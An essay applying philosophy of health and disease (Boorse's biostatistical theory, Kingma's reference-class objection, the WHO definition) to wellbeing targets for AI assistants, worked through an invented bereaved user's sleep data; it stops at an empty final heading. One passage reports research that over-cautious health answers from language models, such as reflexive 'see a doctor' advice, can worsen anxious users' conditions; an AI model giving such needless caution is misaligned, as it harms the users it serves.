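# Specifying wellbeing targets for AI with the philosophy of health and disease

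## What a wellbeing target must specify, and what philosophers of health disagree about

A wellbeing target is an instruction, objective or test that tells an AI system to make people's lives go better, or at least not worse. It settles very little without a baseline, the state or level against which the system judges a person well, unwell, benefited or harmed. Medicine has needed such baselines for much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* points out that nobody can educate physicians or regulate health insurance without some standard for who counts as ill. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether that standard comes from human biology, from values, or from both.

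AI researchers took up the question later. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, and that developers should also build systems that actively support human flourishing. They say more than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so a badly chosen baseline would affect many people.

### One instruction, five open choices

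Consider an invented case. A developer gives an AI assistant the instruction "support the user's wellbeing". A woman whose husband has recently died opens the assistant to draft a letter to the bank about his account. Along the way she mentions that her watch has her sleeping 4.8 hours a night and that she feels low. She has not asked for help with either. The assistant could write the letter and stop there. It could also suggest a sleep routine, ask how she is coping, or offer the number of a grief counsellor. The instruction does not select among these replies, because it leaves five things open:

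1. Which good does the system track? Her sleep, her mood, her friendships and her progress with the paperwork can all move in different directions.
2. With whom does it compare her? For an adult, 4.8 hours is short. Among people in their first weeks of mourning it may be ordinary, and against her own nights a year ago it may be a collapse or no change at all.
3. Where does the cut-off lie? Even with a comparison group in hand, someone has to pick the point on the scale below which sleep or mood counts as abnormal.
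4. Whose values count? She may regard a month of bad nights as a fitting way to mourn. Her family, her doctor and the developer may each disagree.
5. With what does one compare the system's own effect? If she sleeps five hours after the conversation, the assistant has done well relative to last week, and perhaps badly relative to the evening she would otherwise have spent talking to her sister.

Theorists of justice in health have names for two of these. *The metric and the threshold problem for theories of health justice* (Schramme, 2016) separates the "metric problem" of which goods a society ought to provide from the "threshold problem" of how much of them it ought to provide. Solving one does not solve the other. For example, a developer might be quite sure that sleep matters but not know whether 4.8 hours is little enough to mention.

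The metric problem is hard because philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Laukkonen and colleagues sort the theories into four families. On hedonic theories, wellbeing is pleasure, satisfaction and freedom from suffering, so the woman's low mood directly lowers hers. On conative theories, it depends on satisfying desires, including those a person would like to have; she wants a letter, and she may want to grieve. On objective list theories, some things, such as close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and she has just lost one. On perfectionist theories, wellbeing depends on exercising human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom, and she may be showing plenty of both. Laukkonen and colleagues treat the four as reinforcing one another rather than choosing among them. Virtue helps a person reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction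 and then happiness. That seems right for a life that is going well. But the theories conflict in this woman's week, because the attachment that an objective list counts in her favour is also making her miserable, and the assistant must respond to both in a single reply.

### Disease, illness, health and wellbeing

Philosophers of medicine distinguish four words that ordinary speech runs together. "Disease" covers every pathological condition, including wounds and mental disorders. *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* explains that the term is this broad because the debate aims to separate pathological conditions from normal variation, social deviance and moral failing. "Illness" is narrower. In *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness* (1975), Christopher Boorse reserved the word for a disease that makes the person's life go worse, so an abnormality that never troubles anyone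 can be a disease without being an illness. "Health" may mean the absence of disease or something more positive, such as an ability to cope. "Wellbeing" is wider than all of these. Keller (2020), in *What does Mental Health have to Do with Well-Being?*, takes it as a measure of how well a life goes for the person who lives it, so the bereaved woman's wellbeing is low even though she may have no disease.

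Most theorists therefore treat health as a part or a cause of wellbeing, and Keller's examples show why they don't equate the two. He imagines a woman who has devoted her life to building a school. An earthquake destroys it, accidents kill her family and closest friends, and she faces jail on a false charge. Her wellbeing is low on any theory, yet she may be dealing with it all as maturely as anyone could. Keller also imagines a man with lifelong alcoholism who stays out of bars, goes to bed early, makes deep friends in his support group and meets the love of his life there. His mental health has a permanent gap, but he is happier than most people. These thought experiments show that health and wellbeing can diverge, but not how often they do. The first case closely resembles that of the bereaved user, and a system that treated low wellbeing as poor health would look for a fault in her mind.

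Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova, in *Mental Health Without Wellbeing*, propose a middle position, on which mental health is the set of psychological preconditions for pursuing any conception of a good life. An assistant using that standard would give less weight to whether she is happy than to whether grief and short nights have left her unable to pursue what matters to her. By contrast, *Mental Health Is Psychological Well-Being* (2025) defends the view that mental health is psychological wellbeing, which is only one part of wellbeing. Even specialists have not settled the vocabulary. The American Psychiatric Association's *Defining Mental Well-Being* (2026) notes that people use "flourishing", "thriving" and similar terms widely and without a consistent definition. The expert study it introduces identified nineteen dimensions of positive mental health (Dolan 2026, *Scientists identify 19 core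 dimensions of positive mental health*). Neuroscience News reported that the experts classed physical health, income and housing as drivers of wellbeing rather than as part of its definition.

The famous exception is the definition in the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), in force since 1948, which describes health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being" and not just freedom from disease. Critics object that, under this definition, anyone who is merely sad lacks health and has a claim to treatment, and hardly anybody would ever be healthy. Schramme (2023), in *Health as Complete Well-Being*, defends the wording. He reads "complete" as in a complete dinner, which has a starter, a main course and a dessert. On this reading, health must include physical, mental and social well-being, but none of them has to be perfect. The drafters added "complete"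 very late, and no published minutes show who did it or why.

Schramme's reading makes the definition much more sensible, but not usable as a target. He accepts that nothing in the definition fixes how much health is enough. Reading it as a demand for perfection would supply a cut-off, but one that everyone fails. Wahlström, Stier and Buli (2025) record another objection in *What is health?*, that a loss of wellbeing may be a realistic reaction to events and no sign of poor health. This objection fits the bereaved woman exactly. They also note that WHO has since defined wellbeing separately, as a positive state "similar to health", which fits poorly with the idea that the two are the same thing.

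### Promoting a good and avoiding harm

A cautious developer might replace "support wellbeing" with "avoid harm", but how much this changes depends on what counts as harm. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, shows how the two instructions can coincide. If harm is never in a person's best interest, and failing to do something in her best interest always harms her, then an assistant that avoids all harm must also deliver every benefit. The paper separates helpfulness from harmlessness only because its researchers found it easier in practice to distinguish active harm from withholding a benefit. Telling the bereaved woman to pull herself together would be active harm, while writing the letter and ignoring her sleep would at most withhold a benefit. Calling the latter harm requires a view about what she would otherwise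 have received.

Laukkonen and colleagues call the two aims negative and positive alignment, and compare them with preventing disease and promoting health. They grant that harm prevention has clearer criteria of success, on which people can broadly agree. Positive alignment risks paternalism, because a system could nudge people towards a hidden picture of the good life. To avoid this, they would let users and communities choose the goals. That works for someone who has signed up for a coach, but the woman in the example asked only for a letter to the bank and hasn't chosen any goals for her wellbeing.

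A developer who aims only to avoid harm still needs a baseline, and so has to choose a comparison group. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health answers from language models, argues that erring on the safe side may suit a typical user with a real concern but make things worse for a user with extreme anxiety about improbable risks. For example, advice to "see a doctor to be sure" can be prudent for the first user but worsen the second user's disorder.

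### Naturalism, normativism and hybrid accounts

Theories of disease fall into three broad families, which differ on whether a woman with blocked fallopian tubes who has never wanted children has a disease. Maung (2018), in *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?*, applies a leading theory from each family to infertility.

Naturalism is the view that biological facts alone settle what is healthy or diseased. In Boorse's version, an organism has a disease when one of its parts fails to make its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction. A woman with blocked fallopian tubes therefore has a disease, whether or not she wants children. Awkwardly, the same reasoning implies that anyone on the contraceptive pill has one too. Naturalism is attractive because it gives people a way to resist diagnoses that merely express disapproval. Samuel Cartwright claimed in 1851 that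 enslaved Americans who tried to escape had a disease, "drapetomania", and Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". A naturalist can call both diagnoses factual errors, since nothing in these people had malfunctioned. But facts about function do not settle what anyone should do. Boorse leaves that question to the separate, value-laden notion of illness, and Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova object that this only delays the value judgment.

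Normativism is the view that value judgments are part of what makes a state healthy or diseased. Lennart Nordenfelt's theory ties health to a person's own goals, so the woman with blocked tubes has no disease, because the blockage doesn't keep her from anything she needs to be happy. A neighbour with the same blockage who longs for a child does have a disease. Classifying a state as a disease in this way gives a reason to act, which naturalism could not. The usual objection is that normativism counts too many things as diseases. People think of the poor, the ugly and the humourless as worse off without thinking them ill, so a normativist has to explain what makes some misfortunes medical. According to Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, Rachel Cooper answers that a disease is bad to have, unlucky and potentially treatable by medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this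 incomplete because it needs an account of medical treatment that does not already mention disease.

A hybrid account requires both a factual condition, such as dysfunction, and a value condition, such as harm. Jerome Wakefield's account, the most discussed, requires the failure of an evolved function and harm by the standards of the person's culture. The woman's blocked tubes meet the first condition. Her own indifference does not settle whether they meet the second, and Maung concludes that her condition can still count as a disorder in a society that prizes parenthood. Presumably it would stop being one if she moved to a society that attached no importance to having children, even if her body and wishes stayed the same. Philosophers also disagree about how to classify hybrid accounts. Thorell notes that people usually classify them as normativist because of the value condition, while the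 encyclopedia describes them as popular among naturalists, for whom the dysfunction comes first.

All three families count a heart attack as a disease and agree on many other standard cases. But the three labels obscure some positions. Thorell takes up Alex Broadbent's point that the families disagree about two separate questions: whether facts about health involve values, and whether those facts are objective. Someone can hold that health involves values that exist independently of anyone's opinion. A developer who believed that would have to find out which values are correct, and a survey of users would be at best indirect evidence.

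### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Few publications connect these theories with AI, so applying their lessons to AI is mostly inference. They are worth applying because concepts of health, like wellbeing targets, guide action. In *Health Concepts in Medicine*, Lalumera (2025) treats each concept as a tool for particular goals and shows that the choice of concept affects what medicine should aim at, what health systems should fund, and where treatment ends and enhancement begins. Because money and treatment are at stake, philosophers have spent fifty years criticizing and revising proposed baselines. A developer who writes "normal", "harm" or "the user's own goals" into a target is adopting a proposal with known counterexamples.

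Maung draws a more deflationary lesson from the same history. Since the theories disagree about infertility, he would rather argue directly about the ethical considerations it raises than about whether it is a disease. A developer who likewise skipped the theory and had the assistant do whatever would help would still have to make all five choices, because judging what helps also requires a comparison.

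The comparison misleads most where wellbeing depends on more than bodily function. *Health and the Minimally Good Life* calls disease a subcategory of ill-being, which makes it only one way for a life to go badly. Biologists can describe and measure a heart's function, but it is hard to see what the typical output of a marriage or a religious faith would be, so a standard built for organs may not apply to much of what people care about. The complaint against normativism is also weaker here, because including poverty and loneliness is a problem for a theory of disease, but a theory of wellbeing should include them. In the bereaved woman's case, the medical model fits her 4.8 hours of sleep best, because sleep is a bodily process that can be measured and compared with a population. It fits her husband's death worst, because his death is the main thing wrong in her life but not a malfunction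 of any part of her.

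## Setting the baseline at statistically normal function

The bereaved woman's 4.8 hours of sleep are the easiest part of her week to compare with a biological norm. Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory is the most developed account of such norms. In this theory, health is statistically normal biological function within a reference class, the group whose members set what is normal for a given person. Boorse attacked normativism, then the dominant view, in his 1975 paper on disease and illness, and gave a detailed alternative definition in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977).

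Boorse wanted only to explain why medical textbooks and the American Medical Association's list of diseases include the conditions they do. He left mental health out of his 1977 argument because people disagree too much about its vocabulary for it to serve as evidence. A developer who applies the theory to mood or loneliness therefore extends it beyond the cases Boorse used to build it.

### Boorse's definition

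The theory starts from the goals of organisms, meaning the results they keep producing by adjusting to changes around them. Biologists can observe these results without approving of them. The goals form a hierarchy. A cell makes a compound, which helps a muscle contract, which helps a bird build a nest, and at the top are the individual's survival and reproduction. Boorse concedes that what goes at the top depends partly on a biologist's interests, since a geneticist or an ecologist might choose something else. He picks survival and reproduction because they seem to be the goals used in physiology textbooks. He argues that once the goals are set, whether an organ contributes to them is a matter of fact.

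A function is a part's typical contribution to those goals. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make heart sounds, because pumping is what keeps animals alive. A benefit that comes about by fluke doesn't count as a function. Boorse imagines a squirrel that catches its tail in a crack just before it would have run under a car. The tail saves the squirrel's life, but defence against cars is not a function of squirrel tails.

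Whether a contribution is typical depends on the comparison group. Boorse compares people with others of the same species, sex and age group, so his theory counts being unable to walk as a problem in adults but not in babies. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, uses this dependence on a reference class to question whether the theory is as value-free as Boorse believes.

A person is healthy when each of her parts is ready to perform its normal functions, when they are needed, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that lowers some functional ability below that level. Because the standard is "at least" typical efficiency, a long-distance runner's exceptional heart is not a disease. Efficiency is how well a part serves the goals, which can differ from how much it does. A thyroid that secretes too much hormone is working badly, because its job is to secrete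 the right amount. Parts must also be "ready" to function, so a haemophiliac who is never injured still has a disease, because her blood would not clot if she were.

A person can be below the norm for reproduction but not for survival. Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, describes a 23-year-old woman whose hormones make her ovulate very rarely but do her no other harm. Boorse gives no rule for combining the two goals. Autzen (2019), in *Survival, reproduction and health*, argues that combining them through biological fitness, the obvious candidate, has the unwelcome result that hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome is not a disorder.

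Boorse compares health with the mechanical condition of a 1965 Volkswagen. The car is in perfect condition when it matches the designer's specifications. A high-performance carburettor might make the car better without improving its condition as a Volkswagen. Organisms have no designer, so biologists get the specifications by averaging over a large sample. Boorse calls the resulting composite the "species design", and accepts that perhaps no frog or human matches it in every detail. He has kept the definition ever since. Boorse (2024) recalls replacing the word "disease" with the broader "pathological condition" in 1987, and Thorell notes that the wording was otherwise the same in Boorse's 2014 rebuttal of critics.

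### The definition as a procedure

A developer could turn the theory into five steps:

1. Pick a function.
2. Pick a reference class.
3. Plot how efficiently the members of the class perform the function.
4. Set a cut-off.
5. Classify the person by the side of the cut-off on which she falls.

To take invented figures for the bereaved woman, suppose that women of her age sleep 7.0 hours a night on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.0 hour, and that their hours follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The developer sets the cut-off two standard deviations below the mean, at 7.0 − 2 × 1.0 = 5.0 hours. The woman sleeps 4.8 hours, which is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. Only about 1.4% of her class sleep less, so the procedure classifies her sleep as abnormal.

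This calculation doesn't depend on how much sleep anyone needs. About 2.3% of a normal distribution always lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. If every woman in the class lost an hour and a half of sleep a night, the mean would fall to 5.5 hours and the cut-off to 3.5. The same share of women would count as abnormal, but sleeping 4.8 hours would now be ordinary.

The choice of two standard deviations is also a convention. Boorse (2022), in *The Meaning of Clinical Normality*, explains that laboratories commonly use it to report ranges for blood tests, but that there is no general mathematical or medical reason for it. If a device runs twenty independent tests and each labels 5% of people abnormal, 64% of people will be abnormal on at least one. Boorse doesn't find this absurd, since a pathologist can find some small thing wrong with nearly everybody. But an assistant that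 mentioned every such result would bother most of its users most of the time.

A larger problem is that hours of sleep are only an indirect measure of function. The theory requires a plot of how well sleep serves survival and reproduction. Most medical tests are indirect too. According to Boorse, only a few measure function directly, such as timing how long a small wound takes to stop bleeding. Doctors usually rely on indirect measures, such as judging the kidneys by the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Hours of sleep could be misleading whether they are high or low. Someone who sleeps twelve hours a night is far above the cut-off but may still be in trouble, for the same reason as someone with an overactive thyroid, and someone who wakes refreshed after 4.8 hours may have no deficit.

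Even a good indirect test can mislead when the condition is rare. Boorse cites a test that gives the correct result for 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about 49 out of 50 positive results will be wrong. So when a watch records a short night's sleep, the AI has at most a reason to ask the user about it.

### What a developer gains

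The main practical attraction of this baseline is that other people can check the result. Two auditors with the same sleep records, reference class and cut-off must reach the same verdict on the woman's sleep, though they could easily disagree about whether an assistant had "supported her flourishing". A developer could publish the figures, and a regulator could recalculate them.

The theory also separates disease from what society dislikes. Boorse argues that a society could not decide how its members' bodies work, even if it could decide what is morally right for them. He therefore attributed the habit of calling radicals, bohemians and feminists "sick" to a conceptual confusion. An assistant that used a statistical baseline of function would likewise have no grounds for treating a user as unwell because she had joined a strict religious order or held unpopular political views.

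The theory rules out diagnoses that rest on disapproval alone, but it can still classify a disliked trait as a disease if the trait also departs from typical function. In the same paper, Boorse says that one normal function of sexual desire is to promote reproduction, and suggests that homosexuality may therefore be a disease, though not an illness. He adds that the only good reason to want different desires would be that one would be happier with them, and that anyone who believes this should provide evidence. His reasoning is consistent, and it makes the classification practically harmless as he uses it. But most developers would not want a product that classified gay users as diseased, even if it added that nothing follows from the classification.

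### What the theory leaves to other judgments

Boorse separates whether a condition is a disease from whether doctors should treat it. Doctors prescribe contraceptives, circumcise babies and end unwanted pregnancies without thinking they are treating diseases, and they leave many diseases untreated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of naturalism can mislead here because it includes a judgment of badness in the definition of disease, which Boorse does not. An illness, by contrast, must be serious enough to incapacitate the person and so be bad for her, entitle her to special treatment, and excuse behaviour that others would normally criticize.

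Suppose the bereaved woman does sleep less than the norm. To decide whether to mention it, an assistant needs to answer the questions about illness, namely whether the short nights are incapacitating her and whether they are bad for her. It can't answer either one from the distribution of sleep among women her age.

Boorse gives two reasons to value normal function. It helps people survive, which most of them want, and have children, which many of them want. It is also useful for other goals, since working kidneys help with nearly anything a person might plan to do. He thinks health is valuable only for what it makes possible. If a surgeon could replace someone's legs with a nuclear-powered hovercraft that served her goals better, she would be better off but no healthier. He warns that the argument is weaker for the mind, because a desire isn't neutral between plans in the way a kidney is.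 Anyone who recommends normal desires therefore needs more evidence that they do people good.

Some critics suspect that values enter earlier, through the word "dysfunction". Boorse replied in his 1997 rebuttal that a "deficiency" of function just means a smaller contribution to the organism's goals than average, which is arithmetic. In *Health and Functional Efficiency*, Hausman (2014) is sympathetic to the theory but thinks this makes the matter sound too easy. We can't tell from hormone levels alone whether Jack's overactive thyroid works better or worse than Jill's underactive one. Someone first has to establish how well each level serves the body. That is still a factual inquiry, so Hausman's point doesn't support the critics, but it means the third step of the procedure takes much more physiology than a developer with a large table of sleep data might expect. Other critics, including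 Wakefield (2014), object that the theory has too few values in it. Wakefield holds that a dysfunction that harms nobody is not a disorder.

### Conditions that most people have

Tooth decay has been a problem for the theory from the start. Nearly everyone gets it, so it looks typical, yet dentists regard it as a disease. Everyone could have a disease if their diseases differed, just as an engineer could work out the design of a bombsight from a heap of wrecked ones if they had broken in different places. Tooth decay is harder to explain because nearly everyone has the same disease.

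Boorse's first answer is that health requires every part of the body to work typically at every location. Most people have a cavity somewhere, but there may be no single spot on a tooth where most people have one, so each cavity is atypical where it occurs. This answer fails for damage that is the same throughout, such as the lung irritation that polluted air causes in a whole population. His second answer therefore widens the definition, so that a disease can be either a drop below typical efficiency or any limit on function that the environment causes. He admits that this addition is more speculative than the rest of the theory. Even with it, a genetic defect that everybody shared could never be a disease, and neither could the ordinary decline of old age. He calls these results anomalies that need more work.

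If late shifts and bright screens had cut the whole class's sleep by an hour and a half a night, the addition would let Boorse say that the entire population had a disease. But a plot of sleeping hours doesn't show why people sleep as they do, so a system that ran only the five steps would treat the shorter sleep as normal. Its developer would have to add a judgment about causes, and Boorse himself says that the difference between internal and external causes is one of degree.

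A statistical cut-off can miss many cases of diseases that are common but not universal. Peter Schwartz, a philosopher of medicine, raised this problem in 2007, and Thorell repeats two of his examples. In some breeds about 30% of dogs have malformed hips, and more than 17% of men over 70 have urinary trouble from an enlarged prostate. A cut-off at two standard deviations below the mean cannot classify all of those dogs as diseased, because at most a fifth of any distribution can lie that far below its mean, by Cantelli's inequality. In a normal distribution the share is only 2.3%, so most of the men with prostate trouble would also be classified as healthy.

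Hausman replies that statistics need only identify an adequate level of function, which he takes to be the median. Whether a hip is pathological then depends on how much worse it works than a median hip, however many dogs share the fault. This seems right for the dogs, since most of them have sound hips. It doesn't help where the median itself is bad, as it may be with teeth. Thorell reports that in 2012 Hausman had proposed a different standard, the level of function that is readily attainable for many members of the class. This standard fixes the problem, because a full set of sound teeth is attainable today even if most people have cavities. But what people can readily attain depends partly on their dentists and their diet, so a developer would have to decide what dental care and diet to assume.

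One could also define normal function without statistics. Wachbroit (1994), in *Normality as a Biological Concept*, argues that biologists have a concept of normality that is neither statistical nor evaluative, and that physiologists depend on it when they explain things by approximation. In a town where nearly every sixty-year-old has thickened arteries, one woman's arteries might look exactly like the drawing in the textbook. Hers would be abnormal if "normal" meant "common", but against an idealised standard they are normal and her neighbours' are not. On Boorse's theory, the woman is healthy, because function above the typical level is always compatible with health, but so are her neighbours, unless something in the environment thickened their arteries.

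Wachbroit's concept leads to the more natural conclusion about the town, but it is unclear how anyone would find the ideal without looking at averages. Hausman cites Boorse's question of why physiologists regard 20/20 vision as healthy, rather than calling every human eye unhealthy because an eagle's is better. It is hard to think of a reason that doesn't mention what is common among humans. A developer who skipped the survey and wrote "eight hours of sleep" into a target would have the same difficulty justifying that number.

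### Function that changes with the situation

Elselijn Kingma's 2010 paper *Paracetamol, Poison, and Polio* makes an argument that many people regard as the most serious internal problem for Boorse's theory. Thorell sets out her example. Carol's gut works at full capacity when she rests after a meal, and is nearly dormant when she has fasted or is exercising. It is healthy throughout, so the theory must compare her gut with other people's guts in the same situation, or it would count a fasting gut as diseased. Now Carol swallows a poison that paralyses her gut. Almost anyone's gut would stop after that poison, so the theory seems to imply that hers is healthy. Liver failure is likewise the typical response to an overdose of paracetamol, as Thorell notes elsewhere, and scurvy is the typical response to a lack of vitamin C.

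Hausman replied in 2011 that Kingma had conflated two questions. It may be normal for a liver to lose its capacities after an overdose, but it doesn't follow that a liver without those capacities is normal. Health depends on what an organ is disposed to do across a range of situations. Carol's fasting gut would digest a meal if she ate one, but her poisoned gut would not. Thorell reports that Boorse gave Kingma the same answer in his 2014 rebuttal. The answer also fits Boorse's original definition, which already required organs to be ready for typical occasions.

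Kingma was not satisfied, and in 2016 she pointed out that a pregnant woman is less able to run, lift and bend than other women of her age and has a partly suppressed immune system. Comparing her capacities with those of the whole class makes a healthy pregnancy look like a collection of diseases. Thorell answers that the situation includes facts inside the body, such as a fetus in the uterus and the accompanying hormone levels. Other women would have the same difficulties if they were pregnant, so the pregnant woman's dispositions don't differ from theirs.

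This answer handles pregnancy well, but it makes poisoning harder to explain. If hormones in the blood are part of the situation, paracetamol seems to be too, and a healthy liver is also disposed to fail when there is enough paracetamol around it. Thorell can say that the poison has changed the organ itself. That is plausible once there is lasting damage, but less so while the drug is still acting. A proposal in Garson and Piccinini (2014), *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, may do better. They restrict the situations that call for a function to typical ones in which the trait contributes to survival or inclusive fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes, including through relatives). The right rate is one that contributes adequately. On this view, a meal in the stomach calls for digestion whether or not there is poison there too, so a paralysed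 gut falls short. Kingma's argument therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that someone has to specify which circumstances excuse a low reading.

The bereaved woman's short nights raise this difficulty. Mourning may be like fasting, and her sleep will recover when her circumstances change. Or the shock may have changed her capacities, so that she would now sleep 4.8 hours even in a calm month. On Hausman's account, only the second would be pathological. A week of readings would look the same in both cases, and comparing her with other mourners wouldn't settle it, for the same reason that comparing Carol with other poisoned people doesn't. The assistant would need to know how she slept before her husband died and how she sleeps on an easier night, and it might learn more by asking her than from the distribution.

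### Typical but bad, atypical but good

Even if all these repairs succeed and a developer can reliably identify normal function, the developer cannot tell from the baseline alone that a typical state is bad. A man of eighty who asks for help with his failing memory may have a memory that is typical for his age. On Boorse's theory he then has no disease, because his reference class is men of his age. An assistant whose only target was normal function would have no reason to help him, although the memory loss may be what troubles him most. Boorse would not object to helping him, but would deny that the reason to help comes from the concept of disease.

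The baseline also cannot show that an atypical state is good. It permits function above the norm without recommending any, and Boorse thinks there is a principled reason for this. Treatments for function below the norm all aim to restore typical function, but improvements beyond that point have different goals, which can conflict. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that her body allows, and training as a boxer gets in the way of training as a pianist. Choosing between such improvements requires deciding which goals in life are worth pursuing. Developers of positive alignment, which Laukkonen and colleagues propose, would be working almost entirely above the norm, so they could not use it to decide which improvements to pursue.

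The word "normal" makes both limits easy to forget. In his 2022 paper, Boorse argues that it always means "typical" in some sense and never contains a value judgment, though listeners often hear one. "Abnormally warm" is good news in Minnesota in January and bad news in Miami in August. He quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thinks the word quietly implies that "what is normal is also all right". The two disagree about whether this implication is part of the word's meaning, but a grieving user will hear it either way. If an assistant tells her that 4.8 hours of sleep is abnormal, she will probably take it as a warning, and if it says such nights are normal in grief, she'll take it as reassurance. The figures don't justify either message until somebody has also considered how the short nights are affecting her.

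## Choosing the comparison group and the cut-off

The procedure classified the bereaved woman's sleep as abnormal because the developer compared her with all women of her age. Suppose the developer compares her with recently bereaved women instead. In this invented group the mean is 5.8 hours a night, again with a standard deviation of 1.0, so a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean is 5.8 − 2 × 1.0 = 3.8 hours. At 4.8 hours, the woman is one standard deviation below the mean. About 16% of the group sleep less than she does, and the procedure classifies her sleep as normal.

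Nothing about her has changed, and both calculations are correct. But only the wider group would give an assistant a reason to bring up sleep. The developer needs a reason to prefer one group, and it isn't obvious that there is a biological one.

### Kingma's objection

Elselijn Kingma built the best-known objection to Boorse's choice of classes on this point. Kingma argues as follows:

1. What counts as normal depends on the reference class. A level of testosterone that is healthy in a man is a sign of disease in a woman, so Boorse can't simply compare everyone with the whole species.
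2. Some classes give the wrong answer. If very heavy drinkers had a class of their own, their damaged livers would be typical of it, and the theory would imply that they are healthy.
3. Health is therefore normality relative to "appropriate" classes only.
4. Boorse can't exclude the drinkers on the ground that their livers are diseased. His theory is supposed to tell us which livers are diseased, so that would be circular.
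5. He needs some other fact that admits age and sex but keeps out heavy drinking. Kingma finds none, and concludes that the choice of classes is evaluative.

Boorse describes a reference class as a "natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", and Kingma tests whether each part of that phrase can pick out the right classes. If "natural" means common, short-sighted people qualify as a reference class and queen bees don't. If it means a natural kind, people with Down's syndrome seem to qualify as well as men do, since in both cases a genetic structure produces recognisable features. Uniformity doesn't help either, because people with a genetic syndrome can resemble one another closely. If "design" means whatever the genes specify, then Huntington's disease is as much a design as being male.

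One proposed fix excludes the drinkers by admitting a class only if the features its members share do not lower their prospects of survival and reproduction below the species average. Kingma (2012), in *On Elselijn Kingma's What Is It to Be Healthy?*, replied that this rule has trouble admitting men as a class, since women outlive them in nearly all societies.

Kingma imagines a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that it also sorts people into classes by sexual orientation. Homosexuality is a disease on Boorse's theory but not on the rival. No calculation can settle which theory is right, because choosing between them already means deciding whether homosexuality is a disease. She expects Boorse to reply that choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgment, but that this doesn't make the concept of wood value-laden. She accepts this point, which leaves him with the more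 modest claim that his theory gives value-free verdicts once somebody has fixed the classes. That would still be useful, because two auditors who agreed on the class could check each other's results, although they would have to argue about the class in some other way.

The objection has a gap, because even if no fact picks out the right classes, it doesn't follow that values do. *Health as a Secondary Property* accepts that Boorse has no objective justification for sorting people by his classes rather than by postcode or make of car, but denies that disease is value-laden. On this view, health is like colour, which depends on how human observers are disposed to respond and not on what they approve of. This may well protect the concept of disease from Kingma's conclusion, but it is less help to a developer choosing a comparison group. The developer's product will act on people, and the developer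 can hardly defend the choice by saying that humans tend to see things that way.

In *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?*, Kingma later distinguished four levels at which values might enter: ordinary usage, conceptual analysis, how people make dysfunction measurable, and the justification for measuring it that way. Someone could accept Boorse's definition as conceptual analysis and still find values in the measurement. A wellbeing target in working software includes a measurement, so it faces this problem even if Boorse is right about the concept.

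### Medical practice and life history as grounds for the classes

Boorse himself answers that he is describing a concept doctors already have. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) quotes his 2014 reply that rival concepts "exist only in the minds of philosophers". On this view, Boorse doesn't have to rule out heavy drinkers as a comparison group if no doctor uses them as one.

Binney tests this against the way doctors diagnose osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones. In 1994 a World Health Organization report defined it as a bone mineral density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for young adults. By Boorse's rule, doctors should compare a woman of 75 with other women of 75. Instead they compare her with young women, and they use young women as the standard for elderly men too. They do this because they want to predict fractures. A woman of 75 with typical bones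 for her age has a high risk of breaking one, and adjusting for age would hide that risk. Binney concludes that doctors choose the comparison group to suit this purpose, guided by the ethical idea that people with the same risk should receive the same diagnosis. Members of the public in a focus group found the practice "strange", and some clinicians think it gives far too many older women the diagnosis.

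Boorse knew that osteoporosis was a problem for his account. He suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of the human design, in which case young adults would be the right standard for everyone older. But this would make menopause a disease, which he admits medicine does not seem ready to accept, and it doesn't explain why doctors compare old men with young women. So his appeal to medical usage fails for at least one very common diagnosis. Appealing to usage would help an AI developer even less, because there is no settled practice for deciding, for example, whom to compare a lonely user with.

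Paul Griffiths and John Matthewson look to evolutionary biology for a better way to choose comparison groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take a trait's function to be the effect for which natural selection favoured it. They combine this with life-history theory, which studies how organisms divide their effort among growth, reproduction and survival. Infants and adults, or males and females, can then belong to different groups because selection has given them different schedules for dividing that effort. Heavy drinkers don't form a separate group, because selection hasn't given them a schedule of their own. The approach may also offer a principled way to distinguish disease from ageing.

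This is the kind of fact that Kingma asked for, and she had named evolution as the most obvious place to look. She also said that any such account must explain why sickle-cell anaemia is a disease even though natural selection maintains it. A plausible answer is that selection favours the malaria resistance of people with a single copy of the gene, and that the anaemia is a by-product. But an account based on evolution is no longer Boorse's theory, since he rejects evolution as a guide to physiological function. The encyclopedia describes the result as strongly revisionist and doubts that it is still an attempt to define disease.

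Life-history theory seems unlikely to treat recently bereaved people as a separate comparison group, so it doesn't settle which of the two sleep calculations to use. Griffiths and Matthewson also distinguish organisms that are malfunctioning from organisms that are working as they evolved to but are badly off because their surroundings are hostile. If the woman is in the second group, an assistant could have good reason to help her without treating her as ill.

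Kingma's argument shows why it is hard to choose neutrally between the two groups. Mourning might be like age, which changes what we should expect of a healthy person, or like heavy drinking, which does damage. Whether someone accepts mourners as a class depends on whether they already think that bad nights are a healthy part of grief or that grief can injure a person's sleep. We also have to define "recently", since people three months into mourning probably sleep differently from people two years into it.

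Binney's doctors suggest a more practical approach, choosing the comparison group by its purpose and stating that purpose. To judge whether the woman is safe to drive to the bank, the developer should compare her with well-rested drivers, because grief does not make a sleepy driver safer. To judge whether something besides grief is keeping her awake, the developer should compare her with other mourners. The two answers can differ without contradicting each other, and an assistant may need both in the same conversation.

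### Could machine learning choose the classes?

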